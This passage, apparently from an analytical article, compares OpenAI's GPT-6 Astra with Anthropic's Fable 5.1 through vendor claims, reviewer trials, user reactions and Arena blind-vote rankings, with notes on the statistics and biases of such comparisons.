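| Cognition, maker of the coding agent Devin | Testing software and reporting the results | Its internal testing benchmark |
| Harvey, a legal AI company | Spotting unsupported assumptions in legal work | Sol |
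| Jane Street, a trading firm | Coding and trading intuition | Its internal coding benchmarks, and Sol |
| Higgsfield, an AI video company | Complex creative work with up to 20% fewer tokens | "other models we've tested" |

Cognition and Jane Street both call Astra "state-of-the-art" on internal tests, which implies it beat any Claude models they had tried. But they give no scores, and OpenAI chose which customers to quote.

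Jane Street had also praised Fable 5.1 at its launch, when Craig Falls called it state of the art on trading intuition. In OpenAI's post, his colleague John Crepezzi claims only that Astra is a clear step forward from Sol on that test. Jane Street may therefore have found Astra better at coding and Fable 5.1 better at trading intuition, though neither of them says so directly.

Some companies published more useful figures on launch day, collected by Latent Space. Perplexity, an AI search company, reported that Astra scored 0.682 on its WANDR test, 13.5% higher than Fable 5.1, at a 6.1% lower cost per task. That puts Fable 5.1 at about 0.60. Cognition said that Astra came within 0.4 points of the older Fable 5 on FrontierCode and cost 64% less. Cognition's claim, that Astra is cheaper and about as good, is more modest than the one in OpenAI's post.

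### Reviewers with early access

The first long reviews came from people OpenAI had given early access. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry's claims, complained that enthusiasts got an advance look and sceptics didn't, which he called sound marketing but often misleading. He also described Astra as impressive and probably a genuine advance.

Latent Space used more than 20 billion tokens of Astra on work that included building a dozen internal and personal tools and training an AI to play a board game. It concluded that Astra could do the work of an AI engineer. At list prices, 20 billion tokens would cost $20,000 even if all of them were cached input, the cheapest kind. The reviewers said they were doing similar work with Fable and other models, but wrote about Astra because OpenAI had been "most generous with trial limits". They expected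 much of what they learned to apply to the other models too.

*GPT-6 Astra is a banger*, a review in Lenny's Newsletter, reports that Astra succeeded at tasks where Sol and Fable had failed. These included 3D games, a hardware project and a product feature that the reviewer had tried with every model for six months.

The reviewer chose tasks that the other models had already failed, so Astra could only match them or win. The results are good evidence that Astra can do things the reviewer couldn't get from earlier models, but they're a poor comparison of Astra with Claude. A fair test would also include tasks that Fable had completed, because Astra might fail some of those. Most of the earlier failures must have involved Fable 5 or older models, because Fable 5.1 was only two days old when Astra came out.

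### Astra and Fable 5.1 on the same work

A report from Pawel Jozefiak, a blogger who has built a personal AI agent, is more persuasive because his stated bias favours Anthropic. In *I Am an Anthropic Guy. GPT-6 Astra Made Me Resubscribe to Codex* (Jozefiak, 2026), he says his agent runs entirely on Claude models and that Fable 5 had been his default since June. After less than a week with Astra, he called it "a generation ahead at using my computer".

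Jozefiak tried Astra on his own agent system, not on a benchmark, and ran both models at medium and high effort. He cares most about how often he has to correct a model before its work is good enough to use. That is closer to what a customer wants than most benchmark scores, but it depends on his habits and standards. He also used Astra through Codex, which OpenAI had updated at the same time to speed up computer use, so some of the improvement he noticed may have come from Codex rather than Astra.

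Every, a company that publishes a newsletter and makes software, had several employees try Astra on their own projects. In *Astra is worth the fuss. We’re still keeping Fable*, Parrott reports that the employees would use Astra for writing, consulting work and visual prototypes, but keep using Fable 5.1 for complicated products. Astra wrote the first draft of the review in one attempt, and Every's chief executive, Dan Shipper, thought Parrott had written it. Astra also turned employee interviews into a training course close to the one a colleague wanted to teach.

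People at Every found that Astra's weakness was adding text and interface elements that the task didn't need. One of them asked for a cosy island and also got a guided-breathing exercise. Anthropic had found a similar tendency in Fable 5.1. Astra's FrontierCode score may not reflect how often Astra does this, because OpenAI added an instruction telling it not to.

The Chinese blogger 赛博禅心 (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra全量发布！比Fable更快、更好、更省钱*, wrote that Astra always finished tasks faster and better than Fable and used less of the subscription allowance. On $200 plans from both companies, an hour of work used about 6% of the weekly allowance with Astra and 30% with Fable 5.1. The post doesn't describe the tasks or the effort settings.

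Comparisons like this depend heavily on effort settings. Jozefiak cites a trial by the developer Simon Willison in which Fable 5.1 wrote about 2,000 tokens at medium effort and 65,927 at maximum for the same prompt. The two companies' allowances may also differ in size, so the fivefold gap doesn't mean Astra is five times as efficient. Jozefiak estimated that about half of his extra headroom came from OpenAI's plan and half from Astra using fewer tokens.

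Improvado, the marketing-software company, gave both models a spreadsheet with three planted errors. Each found all three, but Fable 5.1 asked more questions and cost 2.2 times as much. Improvado ran the test once, and a model that catches only half of such errors would still find all three one time in eight.

| Tester | Work | Amount of testing | Who judged | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jozefiak | His own agent system | Under a week of daily use | Himself | Astra for computer use |
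| Every | Writing, consulting, design, apps | Several projects | Its own staff | Astra, except for complicated apps |
| 赛博禅心 | Unspecified tasks in Codex | Not given | The blogger | Astra |
| Improvado | One spreadsheet | One run | The company | Either |

### Early reactions from other users

Comments on X in the first days after the launch were similarly divided. One developer preferred Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to Astra for coding because Astra made basic mistakes, such as ignoring a project's instruction file, but found Astra better at computer use. Another thought Fable 5.1 was much better at noticing and correcting its own errors, and found Astra's safety filters more restrictive. A third got weak results from Astra on a private forecasting test and very good ones from Fable 5.1. Others found Astra cheaper, more capable or better at design. According to Latent Space, several users also thought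 Fable 5.1's code was closer to being ready to merge into a project.

Most of these people had used Astra for only a few hours or days, and many were already regular Claude users. Even so, opinion moved towards OpenAI. In an informal poll of one AI commentator's followers, Claude led Sol by about two to one before the two launches. Within days of Astra's release, the split was almost even.

Subscribers paying $20 a month to each company were in practice comparing Astra with Opus 5 rather than Fable 5.1. OpenAI included Astra in its Plus plan, but Jozefiak notes that subscribers to Anthropic's cheaper Pro plan could use Fable only by buying credits. One user with both plans found Astra faster and more reliable than Opus 5.

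### Blind votes

Knowing which model produced an answer can affect how good it seems. Arena, the ranking site also known as LMArena, reduces this problem by having users enter a request and vote between answers from two unnamed models. CodeSOTA's *AI Text Arena* explains that the names appear only after the vote.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each model has a single underlying strength. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

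P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where R_A and R_B are their ratings. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance, a 20-point lead means about 53%, and a 100-point lead means 64%. A computer finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes together. Two models can be ranked even if they have never met. If A beats C 64% of the time and B beats C half the time, A's rating is 100 points above B's.

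The method estimates uncertainty by drawing many random samples from the recorded votes and recalculating the ratings for each. In a CodeSOTA snapshot, a model with about 12,000 votes has a margin of plus or minus six points. Distinguishing a 20-point lead from chance by two standard errors would take roughly 1,200 direct votes between the two models, although votes against other models also help.

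Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) shows that both models entered several of these contests at maximum effort. Fable 5.1 joined the web-development ranking on 2 September and Astra on 5 September. Astra ranked first in early results, which fits Every's preference for its visual prototypes. But the log gives no scores, so it doesn't show whether the lead exceeded the margin of error. Voting on web pages also rewards a good first impression more than code that is easy to maintain.

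Arena added Astra to its general text ranking on 11 September, nine days after Fable 5.1. That ranking may not distinguish well between the best models. In one undated snapshot from Arena, Fable 5 has 1,506 points and the much older Claude Opus 4.6 has 1,505. This means voters were almost equally likely to prefer either model, perhaps because many everyday requests are too easy to show the difference.

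Voters can be biased even when the models' names are hidden. Arena found that voters in some contests favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, which could help Claude with a regular Claude user and Astra with a regular ChatGPT user. Arena now estimates both effects and corrects for them in its text, vision, search and document rankings.

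Fable 5.1 reportedly led Arena's agent ranking, which is based on signs of success or failure in real sessions, such as whether users download the files or complain, rather than on a simple blind vote. Arena changed how it calculates two of those signals in September and October, and many models' scores moved after the second change.

### Where users and benchmarks disagree

Users were more impressed by Astra's computer use than the benchmark scores would suggest. Speed may explain some of the difference, since users notice it but the OSWorld 2.0 score doesn't include it. OpenAI estimated that Astra took about 40 minutes per task on that benchmark, compared with 75 for Sol. It published no equivalent time for Fable 5.1, so its figures don't show whether Astra is also faster than Claude.

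Every's experience with complicated apps agrees with Epoch AI's software engineering score, which also favours Fable 5.1. The comments about code that is ready to merge fit less well with FrontierCode, which tests for that and puts Astra slightly ahead of Fable 5.1. The mismatch could come from the instruction added to Astra's run or from differences between the users' projects and those in the benchmark.

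On **professional work**, Every would give its consulting tasks to Astra, but Fable 5.1 beat Astra on the long projects in AA-Briefcase. These results could both be right, since building one course from a set of interviews is a smaller job than those projects. The evidence on presentations also conflicts. Latent Space reports that Artificial Analysis rated the presentation quality of Astra's work below Sol's. But Hebbia, which makes AI tools for financial firms, found that Astra's slide decks followed the brief 17% more faithfully than those of the next-best model, which it didn't name.

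One person's trial can't settle disagreements like these, partly because it covers so few tasks. If two equally good models are given the same ten tasks, with no ties, one of them will win at least seven about a third of the time. More tasks would reduce the effect of luck, but a web designer and a database engineer could each run a hundred tasks from their own work and still correctly reach opposite conclusions.

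*It's just a model* (2026), a blog post from a week after the launch, describes a "whiplash" between the excitement over Astra's games and 3D scenes and the experience of using it. In *Astra for Coding* (2026), the developer Armin Ronacher called Astra incredibly impressive but questioned whether such models improve what programmers produce at all. He compared AI engineering to a system that demands ever more effort without better output.

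Users were less happy with GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that most feedback was negative, although some people liked the model. He found that it could solve extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what the user wanted. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with".
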